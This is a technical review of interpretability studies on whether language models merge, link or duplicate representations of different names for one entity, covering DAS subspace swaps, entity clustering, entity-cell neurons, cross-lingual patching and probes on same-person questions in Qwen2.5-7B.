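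The researchers also separated names from values at the right-hand side of each line, where they found 10 directions that predict the digit and 26 that predict the variable receiving it. Swapping only the digit directions had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the variable directions did in 87%. The record at "b = a" thus seems to contain b's name and its own copy of the digit.

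Copying a value is different from merging two variables. If the program continues with "a = 7", b should still be 5, because "b = a" gave b the value that a had at the time. If the model had merged a and b, the new value would reach both. Changing b instead of a also distinguishes a merger from a one-way link, in which b has no value of its own and the model looks up a whenever it needs b:

| Program | Query | Value copied | Variables merged | b leads to a |
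|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5, b = a, a = 7 | b | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| a = 5, b = a, b = 7 | a | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The published experiments do not include this test. In most programming languages the correct answer is 5 both times, but names behave differently. Given "Alice lives in Paris. Alice is also called Carol. Alice moves to Rome," Carol lives in Rome. A model that had duplicated facts, copying "Paris" to Carol, would answer correctly before the move but not after it. A model that gave both names the same tag could find the newest fact with that tag, whichever name the text used.

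Copying in this small network does not show that large language models copy facts between names. The network was trained only on assignments, and such training favors copying because an assignment copies a value. In Oh and Demberg's experiments with boxes, the models mostly kept the old record and redirected the lookup when queried, instead of copying.

### What a successful swap proves

The pronoun results depend on DAS, and researchers disagree about what it shows. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Their toy network takes a number x, computes the activation h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output is always x, through h₃, because h₂ is always 0, although changing h₂ would change the output. The first coordinate, h₁, varies with x but has no effect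 on the output.

Suppose x is 1, and a second run has x = 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the part that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives

h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)  
output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output is now 5, as if the swap had replaced x, but h₃ has not changed. The swap used a difference in h₁, which does not affect the output, to activate h₂, which is normally inactive.

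Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to", the model answers "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. Intervening on a direction that DAS found in the layer 8 MLP removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but only 13.5% without the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. Replacing the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. By contrast, intervening on a direction that DAS found in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, reversing it, and still removed 127.5% without the part that the heads responsible for the answer cannot read. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a position has to pass through, and checking how the model uses what the search finds.

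Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* against calling such directions illusions. They apply the same check to h₃, the direction that everyone accepts. Without the part that cannot reach the output, swapping along h₃ gives 1.8 instead of the correct 5 in the example above, so anyone using this check would reject a correct explanation.

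However, the 1.8 comes from using the remaining direction at its reduced length. Stretching it back to length one first, as an ordinary swap along a direction requires, gives an output of 5. The output is also 5 for the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, because only one direction in this network reaches the output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating its middle layer would exchange the two directions.

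The reply is stronger on the experiments. The direction in the MLP changed GPT-2's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components produce the answer together, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. Makelov and colleagues also report a direction that made GPT-2 XL give a different city for a landmark. Wu and colleagues object that the search used a single pair of facts. A direction trained that way may only return the second fact's answer, and it is weak evidence of how the model stores facts. They argue that DAS, like any trained method, needs many training examples and a test on different ones.

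The two groups agree on the main case more than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that intervening on the MLP direction rarely changes the answer, while intervening on a direction in the residual stream after the same layer changes it in 70 to 75% of cases.

A more general objection applies when the alignment is more flexible than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the alignment, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that every layer preserves all information about the input and can still lead to any output. In effect, a flexible enough alignment can read the whole input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and write an activation that produces it, so the test can succeed even when the alignment, rather than the network, carries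 out the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this on the task with Mary and John. A flexible alignment reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained language models with random weights. The accuracy of linear alignments, the kind that DAS uses, followed the model's accuracy on the task more closely during training. Sutter and colleagues therefore advise using linear alignments when there is reason to think that the model encodes the feature linearly. However, they have no general way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and even linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

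Their results also suggest testing alignments on names that did not appear in training, since the flexible alignment did badly on such names. The theorem guarantees only that an alignment exists, and finding one that works on new cases is much harder. Makelov and colleagues likewise found that DAS can overfit when its training examples contain few names.

The pronoun study avoids the worst of these problems because it used linear alignments in the residual stream. Its scores would be more convincing if they were compared with scores from the same search on an untrained copy of each model, especially since they come from the best of many layers.

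For aliases, the safeguard is to hold out whole pairs of names. Researchers could train an alignment on pairs such as Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, then use it to swap the model's representation of the person called Tully into a sentence about Caesar. The training pairs did not include Tully and Cicero, so if the model then gives Cicero's birthplace, the model must have supplied the connection. But it could have connected the names by following a link in an earlier layer. To tell a link from a merger, researchers would have to repeat the swap in layers before and after the suspected link, using a fact that the model had learned under only one of the names.

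## Clusters and neurons shared by different names for a famous entity

Most of the experiments described so far used people who existed only in a prompt. A model learns during training that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, so any connection between the two names must be in its weights. One way to look for it is to compare the activations that different names for the same famous entity produce.

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether the mentions of one entity form a cluster, separate from the mentions of others. They tested GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on 164,516 sentences covering 7,877 entities and 24,289 different names. Since a name's token cannot carry information from later words, the researchers gave the model each sentence twice in a row and took the activation at the last token of the name in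 the second copy, when the model had already processed the full sentence once.

### Purity and inverse purity

For each entity, they averaged the activations of all its mentions to get a centroid. The entity's cluster then consists of every mention, of any entity, that lies closer to this centroid than to any other. With N mentions in total, the two scores are

purity = (1/N) × Σₑ (mentions of the commonest entity in cluster e)  
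inverse purity = (1/N) × Σₑ (mentions of e in cluster e)

The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity).

In an invented example with six mentions, each activation is a single number. Cicero's centroid is (0 + 1 + 8)/3 = 3, and Caesar's is 10.

| Name in the text | Entity | Activation | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Cicero | 0 | Cicero |
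| Cicero | Cicero | 1 | Cicero |
| Tully | Cicero | 8 | Caesar |
| Caesar | Caesar | 9 | Caesar |
| Caesar | Caesar | 10 | Caesar |
| Caesar | Caesar | 11 | Caesar |

Cicero's cluster has two mentions, both of Cicero. Caesar's cluster has four mentions, and three are of Caesar. Purity is (2 + 3)/6 = 0.83, and inverse purity and F1 are the same. Purity and inverse purity differ only when another entity has more mentions in a cluster than the cluster's own entity does. Inverse purity is the share of mentions that lie closest to their own entity's centroid.

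Now suppose that the activation for "Tully" is 5. Cicero's centroid moves to 2, all six mentions lie closest to the right centroid, and every score is 1. But "Tully" is still four units from the nearest "Cicero", while the two mentions of "Cicero" are one unit apart. Two names can therefore get a perfect score without sharing a representation, as long as their mentions are closer to their joint average than to anyone else's.

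### Ambiguous names and varied names

Sakata and colleagues scored two kinds of difficulty separately. One is ambiguity, when a name can stand for several entities, as "Oxford" can mean the city, the university or a town in Mississippi. The other is variation, when an entity has names with different spellings. They measured variation by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one name into another, dividing by the length of the longer name, and averaging over all pairs of the entity's names. Turning "Cicero" into "Tully" takes six edits and the longer name has six letters, so this pair scores 1, the maximum.

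At their best layers, the models had average F1 scores across all difficulty levels of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 for varied ones. FastText, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, scored 0.35 for ambiguous names and 0.61 for varied ones. GPT-2 had the lowest model score for varied names, 0.66, which is only slightly higher than FastText's.

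The layer matters a great deal, as the scores for Llama-2 7B show:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous names | 0.381 | 0.808 | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.868 | 0.844 | 0.877 |
| Varied names | 0.290 | 0.473 | 0.695 | 0.779 | 0.817 | 0.761 | 0.635 |

At layer 0, the activation reflects only the name's last token, so the country and the US state called "Georgia" have the same activation. Most of the improvement for varied names comes in the next three layers. The model may be connecting different names for the same entity in those layers, but it is also combining the tokens of each name, which would help even if it treated every name separately.

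The later decline is harder to explain, because in the toy model, linked names and names with duplicated facts became more similar in later layers. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes. Their method may also contribute, because the next word in a repeated sentence is whatever followed the name the first time. If the model copies that word, its late activations would depend on the sentence as well as on the entity.

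All five models did noticeably worse on entities whose variation exceeded 0.8, which is where Cicero and Tully would fall. Llama-2 7B, for example, scored 0.5 on the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés". Its answers were also less consistent for such entities. It was asked when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters, using each organisation's various names. The most common answer accounted for 71% of responses on average for 20 organisations with similar names, and 39% for 20 with very different names.

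The wrong answers were often close. For example, the model dated the founding of "Holy Cross Brothers" to 1847 and that of "Brothers of Holy Cross" to 1845. A merged representation with only a vague date could produce this, but so could two representations with slightly different dates. The comparison also did not control for the possibility that organisations with very different names are less familiar to the model.

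### Directions chosen with the answers in hand

Before computing these scores, Sakata and colleagues used the entity labels to reduce every activation to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis. This method finds directions along which mentions with the same label are close together and mentions with different labels are far apart. If "Taugrés" is labelled Saski Baskonia, the method favours directions that bring the two names together, whether or not the model uses those directions.

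The paper describes no held-out data for this step. Its 80/20 split was for a separate linear probe, which the researchers trained on activations they had already reduced. So they seem to have chosen the directions, computed the centroids and scored the result on the same mentions.

They needed to reduce the activations somehow, because in a large space even random vectors score well. When each mention was 4,096 random numbers, F1 was 0.99, higher than the 0.93 for Llama-2 7B's full activations. Sakata and colleagues attribute this to the "curse of dimensionality", a general name for problems with distances in large spaces. More specifically, each mention helps to determine its own centroid. If an entity has n mentions, each consisting of d random numbers with variance 1, the expected squared distances are

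to its own centroid: d × (1 − 1/n)  
to another entity's centroid: d × (1 + 1/n)

Entities in this dataset have about 21 mentions on average. With d = 4,096, the distances are about 3,901 and 4,291, and random variation is too small to hide the difference. With d = 20, they are about 19 and 21, random variation hides the difference, and F1 falls to 0.01.

Comparing the models' scores in 20 dimensions with the random vectors' 0.01 is unfair and makes the models' scores look impressive. The researchers generated the random vectors with 20 numbers each, so they never used the labels to choose the directions. A fairer baseline would start with 4,096 random numbers per mention and reduce them in the same way as the activations.

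It's hard to say how much the labels raised the models' scores. For Llama-2 7B, the reduction has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 adjustable numbers, or about ten per entity, which leaves some room to memorise particular names. But memorising can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure with the same labels gave 0.817 at layer 8 and only 0.635 at layer 32. The activations must differ in how easily they group by entity. Fitting the directions on half of the entities and scoring the other half would give a better estimate.

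Even a high score on held-out entities would be consistent with all three accounts, as high similarity was in the toy model. The score could also reflect shared context, because the model has just processed the full sentence, and sentences containing either of a team's names tend to be about basketball.

In one experiment, Sakata and colleagues came closer to showing what the model can do with these activations. They inserted a mention's activation into a new prompt in place of X and asked whether X referred to A or B, where the wrong option was the most easily confused entity, such as San Francisco for San Diego. With activations from early layers, Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy correlated only weakly with an entity's F1 score (0.18). The result also pools all names, so it doesn't show whether an activation for "Taugrés" would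 make the model choose "Saski Baskonia".

### One neuron for Barack Obama

The idea of a "grandmother cell", a single brain cell that codes for one's grandmother, began as a joke in a 1969 lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025). In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for similar units, which they call entity cells, in language models. These are MLP neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds.

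To find a candidate cell for an entity, they did the following:

1. Write prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump".
2. Record every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Subtract the neuron's average over 399 general prompts and divide by its standard deviation over those prompts, which gives a value z.
3. Compute each neuron's stability score, S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + 0.000001), over the prompts about the entity.
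4. Choose the neuron with the highest score in the whole model.

The score favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. For example, a neuron with z values of 8, 10 and 12 on three prompts scores 61, while one with values of 2, 10 and 18 scores 15, although both average 10.

The score is less reliable when there are few prompts. The paper lists 100 attributes for its templates, but also reports using two prompts per entity to find the cells. With two prompts, a neuron could have values of 3.00 and 3.01 by chance and score about 1,800. Choosing a neuron by its score is therefore only a first step, and interventions have to provide the evidence that it matters.

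Yona and colleagues tested 200 popular entities, and the results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B. For 99% of the entities, the chosen neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28. The first intervention multiplied the neuron's activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a normalised measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, the same kind of test caused a substantial loss specific to the entity without disrupting the model generally.

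The researchers describe this as evidence that the neuron is necessary, which overstates the result. A multiplier of 0 would remove the neuron's contribution, whereas −3 replaces it with three times its opposite. The model might work without the neuron but still fail when the intervention pushes its activations away from Obama.

The second intervention was meant to make the model recall the entity without its name. The model had a right answer among its five most likely next tokens for 109 of 262 questions about these 131 entities. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in those 109 questions with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activation at X to an average over many entities. They then set one neuron to the target entity's value. The model now had a right answer in its top five for 63.3% of the questions. The figure was 1.8% with the average alone or with another entity's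 neuron.

At least one answer was right for 41 of 79 entities with a single neuron, compared with 42 with the top five. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 200 times the neuron's usual deviation from its average and kept the best one for each entity, so the 63.3% figure is probably optimistic.

The effects were much weaker in other model families. The table gives counts out of the same 200 entities, and the last column shows how often a different form of a name led to the same top neuron.

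| Model | Passed the suppression test | Also passed the injection test | Same neuron for other name forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | Most |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Qwen3-8B also had candidate neurons in early layers, but only 42 entities passed the filters for both interventions. The other models may spread an entity over many neurons, so a method that looks for single neurons would miss a shared representation.

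### Which names reached the same neuron

Yona and colleagues tested different name forms for three entities. They varied the spelling and phrasing of "Barack Obama", compared "FBI" with its full form, and wrote "Paris" in several scripts. Most of the Obama variants led to neuron 10,941 in layer 2. Both forms of the FBI's name led to a single neuron in layer 2, and the versions of "Paris" led to a single neuron in layer 1.

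The versions of "Paris" in different scripts share no letters but sound much the same. "FBI" is the initials of the full name, and texts often print the two side by side. The paper reports no test with an unrelated second name, such as "Tully" for Cicero. Mark Twain was among the 200 entities, but his neuron failed the suppression test, and the paper reports no test of "Samuel Clemens".

A shared last token may explain some of the matches, because the method records activations at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, and so do Troy and Helen of Troy, although each pair names two different things. Japan and the Empire of Japan also share a top neuron, while New York and New York City, which end in different words, do not. Any variant of "Barack Obama" that ends in "Obama" could also match because of its last token.

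Madrid and Atlético de Madrid also both passed the suppression test with the same neuron. So a test can seem to show an effect specific to one entity if its control is an unrelated person, such as Donald Trump. Related entities with similar names would make better controls.

The FBI result is the hardest to explain this way, since one name ends in "FBI" and the other in "Investigation". But for the name variants, the researchers only checked which neuron ranked first, and the FBI was not among the 200 entities in the larger causal tests. A useful follow-up would suppress the neuron found with "FBI" and then ask questions using each name. If the answers fail under both names, both at least depend on the same neuron.

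### The same place in another language

Translated names provide many more pairs, some with completely different spellings. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages. They then compared the model's five most likely completions with those for the English name, giving more weight to the top ones. This measures agreement, so two identical wrong answers count as consistent. As a baseline, they removed the subject, since "is the capital of" already suggests a country.

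Agreement was lower for languages less similar to English. In the Llama models and the bidirectional model XLM-R, a different script had the largest effect. Encoder-decoder models were less sensitive to script. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement began to recover in the middle layers but dropped again in the last layer, so the names may lead to similar information that the model then doesn't convert into the same word.

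Ai and colleagues also tried to make the two versions agree by patching. They ran the model on the English statement, recorded the activations of selected MLP neurons in four or five layers at every token, and copied them into the run with the foreign name. This raised agreement in the larger encoder and encoder-decoder models but did little in the smaller ones. The reverse was true for Llama, where patching helped the model with 1 billion parameters but not the one with 8 billion.

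If both names had led to the same representation before the patched layers, the patch would have replaced activations with nearly identical ones and changed little. The runs must therefore still have differed at those layers whenever the patch helped. A patch that didn't help could mean either that the representations had already converged or that the chosen neurons didn't matter. The patch also covered every token, so it could have carried over parts of the answer as well as the subject's identity.

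Training had a clearer effect. Agreement improved substantially in a model whose further training included sentences with entity names swapped into other languages, and in one trained to align translated words. Instruction tuning and larger model size improved it much less. Seeing two names in the same sentence frame may therefore help a model connect them.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, used patching to separate the subject from the rest of the question. They studied XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5 in English and ten other languages, using only facts the model already recalled correctly. In one test, they copied the activation at the last token of the English prompt "France's capital is" into the Spanish prompt "La capital de Alemania es". At certain layers, this made models answer with the English name of Germany's capital. The copied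 activation carried the request to name the capital in English, while the country still came from the Spanish prompt.

A request the model built from English text therefore worked on a country called "Alemania", a word quite unlike "Germany". In a second test, the two prompts named the same country but asked for different facts. At some middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, the copied activation changed which fact the model gave but not the language of the answer. Fierro and colleagues conclude that representations of subjects and relations are largely independent of language, and that language matters when the model extracts the answer. This would also explain why the agreement Ai and colleagues measured fell in the last layer.

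The model could store duplicate sets of facts for "Germany" and "Alemania" in the same format, so that an English request can retrieve facts from either set. The result therefore doesn't show that the two names lead to one set. Selecting facts that the model could already recall in each language makes duplication more likely.

### How early would a link have to act?

The entity cells are stronger evidence for merging than the clusters, because changing an entity cell changes what the model recalls, while a cluster shows only that activations are similar along directions the researchers chose. If two unrelated names for an entity depended on the same cell for their facts, it would be hard to argue that the model stores a separate copy of the facts for each name, at least for a model with cells as selective as some of those in Qwen2.5-7B.

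A link from one name to the other is harder to rule out. The neuron for Paris is in layer 1 and the one for the FBI is in layer 2, so a link would have to act in the first two or three layers, while the model is still combining the tokens of each name. That leaves few layers in which the second name could have a separate representation with its own facts. But if a link did act that early, all later representations would look merged, including the clusters at layer 8.

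The injection test could help here if the model had learned a fact under only one name. Suppose researchers taught it a new fact using only the name "Federal Bureau of Investigation", then activated the shared neuron at X and asked about that fact. The model should recall it as readily as older facts if it belongs to a representation that both names share, but not if it belongs to a separate state for the full name, before any link. The questions in the published test can't distinguish these cases, because facts about famous entities appear in training text under all their common names.

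Fame may affect the result in another way. Yona and colleagues chose popular entities and found reliable neurons more often for the most popular ones, while Llama-2 7B did poorly on a basketball team with an unfamiliar second name, "Taugrés". A model could have a single representation for Paris across every script common in its training data, but a separate one for "Taugrés" with hardly any facts attached.

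## Classifiers and patching on whether two names belong to one person

The experiments on famous entities gave a model one name at a time. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) gave models two names, asked whether both belonged to one person, and examined the activations behind the answers. They mostly analyzed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model in which entity cells were clearest.

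The researchers took 601 people from the Wikidata database, each with a usual name and a second name, such as a birth name, pseudonym or nickname. They had both names in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. A prompt might ask in Marathi whether George Eliot and Mary Anne Evans are the same person, with the names in either script, so that only the script of the names changes. For comparison, the researchers also asked about pairs of different people, such as Lady Gaga and Reese Witherspoon. The two people in a pair almost always had the same occupation.

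In an earlier version of the dataset, changing the script could also change the name, which is an easy mistake to make with aliases. For Babe Ruth, the Latin field read "Babe Ruth" but the Devanagari field read "George Herman Ruth". The researchers rebuilt the dataset and checked every pair by hand.

Each question had three wordings, and the letters A and B took turns to stand for "yes", so a model that simply preferred one letter would gain nothing. The researchers measured the margin

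m = z(yes) − z(no)

where z is the model's raw score for the letter that stands for each answer. The model answers "yes" when m is above zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and question language | Same person, Devanagari | Same person, Latin | Different people, Devanagari | Different people, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Marathi | 8.5 | 35.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
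| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 28.2 | 56.3 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Mistral-Small 24B, Marathi | 14.3 | 40.1 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Sarvam-M 24B, Marathi | 75.2 | 82.0 | 65.6 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Marathi | 91.8 | 96.6 | 25.2 | 34.1 |

Qwen rejects nearly every pair of names that belong to different people, but it also rejects most pairs that belong to the same person, especially in Devanagari. Gemma accepts most pairs of either kind.

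### Spelling, familiarity and knowledge

Most second names in the dataset are longer or shorter versions of the first, so a model could do fairly well by comparing letters. Qwen seems to do more than compare letters when the names are in Latin script. Under Marathi prompts, it accepted 38.5% of the 58 pairs whose Latin spellings were least alike and 32.1% of the 154 pairs whose spellings were most alike, but only 0.3% of the pairs of different people. Something it learned in training must therefore connect names that look unrelated. This could be a merged representation, a link, or a trace of having often seen the two names together.

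In Devanagari, Qwen accepted only 7.2% of those 58 pairs. This may be because it splits Devanagari names into an average of 16.5 tokens, compared with 5.7 for the Latin forms. To test this, Gopal and colleagues converted the Devanagari names into Latin letters with five automatic schemes. The names shrank to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens, but accuracy did not reliably improve. The schemes produced spellings like "imdira gamdhi" for Indira Gandhi, and matched the usual spelling for at most 4.5% of names. When the researchers substituted the usual Latin spelling, accuracy rose to its normal Latin level.

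So a spelling's familiarity seems to matter more than its length. A model could have a single representation of George Eliot that covers both her names and still fail to retrieve it from a spelling it has rarely seen.

### A probe and a classifier that reads only letters

To find out whether Qwen's activations contained the right answer when its output was wrong, Gopal and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict "same person" or "different people". They trained it on prompts with names in Latin script and tested it on prompts about 120 other people with names in Devanagari. The probe reads a single activation at the question mark, after the model has processed both names, whereas the pair probes described earlier compare two activations. Any comparison of the names is therefore done by the model, not the probe.

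The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.925, which is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of pair, while Qwen's own answers scored 0.525. A simpler classifier, trained without the model's activations, scored 0.933. It used only five features of the two spellings, such as how many characters they share and whether their last tokens match. The probe's higher score therefore doesn't by itself show that Qwen represents which names belong to one person but doesn't use that information in its answers.

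Training the probe on random labels, the usual control for memorisation, would not have exposed this problem. Similar spelling is a real clue that two names belong to one person, even for people outside the training set, so a probe can use it without memorising anybody.

The researchers then chose new pairs of different people whose names resembled each other about as much as the true pairs did. They retrained both classifiers, with these results for Marathi prompts:

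| Pairs of different people | Probe | Spelling classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Matched for occupation and country | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| Also matched for similar names, where possible | 0.908 | 0.796 |

The probe now had an advantage of 0.112, with a 95% interval of 0.067 to 0.163. Where the spelling classifier was wrong, the probe was right 65% of the time. The activations therefore contain relevant information that these five features don't capture. That information could still be a subtler spelling clue, or which names are familiar.

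The matching was also incomplete. When a person's second name is a longer form of the first, no stranger's name will resemble the first as closely. Only 144 of the 601 pairs had a close match, and only 25 of those were in the test set.

Few pairs in this dataset are like Cicero and Tully, two dissimilar names for one person. Only 18 of the 120 test pairs had Devanagari spellings with a similarity of 0.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. With the original comparison pairs, the probe recognised 39% of these 18 pairs as the same person, and the spelling classifier recognised 22%. The probe therefore missed most of the pairs for which it would be most useful. It may rely on resemblance because names for one person usually look alike in its training examples.

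### A threshold in the wrong place

Qwen's margins contain more information than its answers. Suppose three same-person pairs have margins of −1, −2 and −3, and three pairs of different people have margins of −6, −7 and −8. The model answers "no" every time, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5, even though every same-person pair has a higher margin than every pair of different people. Adding 4.5 to every margin would make all six answers correct.

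Gopal and colleagues did the same with Qwen, using a constant they chose on separate validation data. The table shows the results for Marathi questions with Devanagari names, with each pair's margins averaged across prompts.

| Method | Same-person pairs accepted | Different people accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own answers | 5.8% | 0.8% | 0.525 |
| Margin plus a constant | 80.8% | 5.0% | 0.879 |
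| Probe at the second name | 88.3% | 1.7% | 0.933 |
| Spelling classifier | 88.3% | 1.7% | 0.933 |

The constant recovers (0.879 − 0.525)/(0.933 − 0.525) = 87% of the gap between the model and the probe, so most of Qwen's wrong answers in this test come from a threshold for answering "yes" that is too high. Malayalam is an even starker example. With both names in Malayalam script and the question in Malayalam, Qwen accepted only 5.3% of true pairs, yet its AUROC was 0.925. AUROC is the probability that a true pair gets a higher margin than a false one, and it does not depend on a threshold.

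The threshold explains only part of the difference between scripts. Among the 144 pairs with a close match in spelling, the AUROC was 0.90 for Latin names and 0.75 for Devanagari names, so Qwen is worse at telling the pairs apart in Devanagari when spelling is little help.

This affects how we should read any experiment that asks a model directly whether two names match. Pythia-12B did barely better than chance on such questions, and its balanced accuracy was almost the same as Qwen's. It accepted about a third of the true pairs, so it must have accepted nearly as large a share of the false ones. A different threshold would probably have helped it much less than it would have helped Qwen.

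### Patching the names

The researchers next looked for where the names influence the answer. They ran Qwen on a prompt with at least one name in Latin script and copied activations from that run into a run on the same people with both names in Devanagari. They used only pairs that Qwen got wrong in Devanagari and right in the other run, for every wording and both letter assignments. This left 12 held-out pairs for Marathi questions, 15 for Hindi and 24 for English, so the figures are rough. The table shows how much patching a single layer raised the margin, averaged over layers 10 to 18.

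| Position | Marathi | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| Second name | 2.66 | 3.16 | 2.85 |
| Question mark | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Last token | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.33 |

A patch in one layer rarely changed the answer itself. Patching both names and the question mark throughout layers 12 to 17 corrected 50% of the Marathi answers, 60% of the Hindi ones and 71% of the English ones. Qwen still gave the right answer for every matched pair of different people.

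Patching the second name's position had a large effect and patching the first had almost none, even when the researchers reversed the order of the names. This suggests that the effect depends on position rather than on Qwen misreading one particular name. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the second name is the first place where the model can compare the two.

The weak effect at the first name is harder to interpret. Gopal and colleagues stored activations at four positions in each prompt, which suggests that they patched one token per name, and they began at layer 8, so Qwen may have read the first name from its other tokens or in earlier layers. They caution that the result does not prove that Qwen read the first name correctly.

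Another control tested whether the patch carried the person's identity. The researchers took the second name's activation from a Latin run about somebody else. If the patch worked mainly by identifying the person as, say, George Eliot, an activation from a run about another person should help much less. For Marathi questions, the right person's activation raised the margin by 2.09 more than the wrong person's (interval 0.41 to 3.84). For Hindi and English, the intervals for this difference included zero. Much of what the patch carried may therefore have been a judgement that two names match, whoever they belong to.

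The researchers also patched prompts about 600 invented people, whose names combined parts of real Marathi names, and again found a much larger effect at the second name than at the first. For Marathi questions, the average effect was 0.74 at the second name and 0.01 at the first, compared with 2.15 and 0.03 for real people over the same layers. Because the invented people don't exist, the model must use the second-name position at least partly to compare names in general. With Latin names and English questions, Qwen accepted 25.9% of the true pairs for invented people and 56.3% for real people. Knowledge of real people might explain that difference, but Qwen also became less likely to answer "yes" overall, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

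The pattern was less clear in other models. In Mistral-Small 24B, patching the second name also had more effect than patching the first, but the effects were about a tenth as large as Qwen's. In Gemma, with Marathi questions, patching the question mark had a larger peak effect than patching the second name.

### One direction that moves the answer

The patches above replaced the whole activation. Gopal and colleagues also tried a subspace swap, which copied only the part along a single direction. They chose this direction by averaging the gradient of the margin with respect to the activation over training examples. The table compares this "sensitive" direction with several others at the second name in layer 16, again by how much each patch raised the margin.

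| What the patch copied | Marathi | English |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 2.54 | 4.90 |
| Sensitive direction | 1.30 | 2.65 |
| Average difference between the two scripts | 3.50 | 4.33 |
| The direction a probe reads | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Random direction | −0.01 | 0.05 |

The sensitive direction accounted for about half the effect of the whole activation. The researchers chose this direction for its influence on the margin, so the result mainly shows that the Latin and Devanagari runs differ along it consistently enough to change the margin.

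Patching along the probe's direction had no effect, even though the probe predicts the right label well. This does not prove that Qwen doesn't use that direction. The patch can change the output only if the two runs differ along the direction and later layers respond to it. If a Latin run and a Devanagari run have nearly the same value there, copying that value has almost no effect, even if the model uses the direction heavily.

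The researchers also varied how far they moved each activation along the sensitive direction. In nine comparisons, each with 10 to 23 people, using the distance measured for the right person had no detectable advantage over using one measured for somebody else. The intervals were wide, so the researchers could have missed a moderate advantage. Still, this is what one would expect from a direction that encodes how well two names match, because a code for the person should depend more on who the person is.

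In a last experiment, the researchers did not run the test prompt in Latin script. Instead, they averaged the changes that Latin spellings caused for 361 training people and added the resulting vectors at the second name in layers 12 to 17. Qwen then accepted 33.5% of true Marathi pairs, up from 6.5%, and still rejected 98.5% of pairs naming different people. But adding one constant to the margin gave nearly the same result, 31.2% and 98.8%. The vectors also raised acceptance of pairs already in Latin script, from 34.0% to 62.9%, so they mostly made the model more likely to say "yes" rather than specifically repairing its handling of Devanagari. With one of the three wordings, however, the model accepted 42.5% of true pairs with the vectors, compared with 30.8% with a threshold shift at the same error rate.

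### Merged, linked or merely familiar

The right label was easy to decode, a misplaced threshold caused most of the wrong answers, and the second name was the best place to change them. These results could occur whether Qwen has one shared representation for George Eliot and Mary Anne Evans or two linked ones. The model could detect at the second name that the shared representation has come up again, or it could follow the link between two representations and then make the same comparison. Either process could produce a similar signal that the names match, and by layers 12 to 17 the patches seem to have carried mostly that signal.

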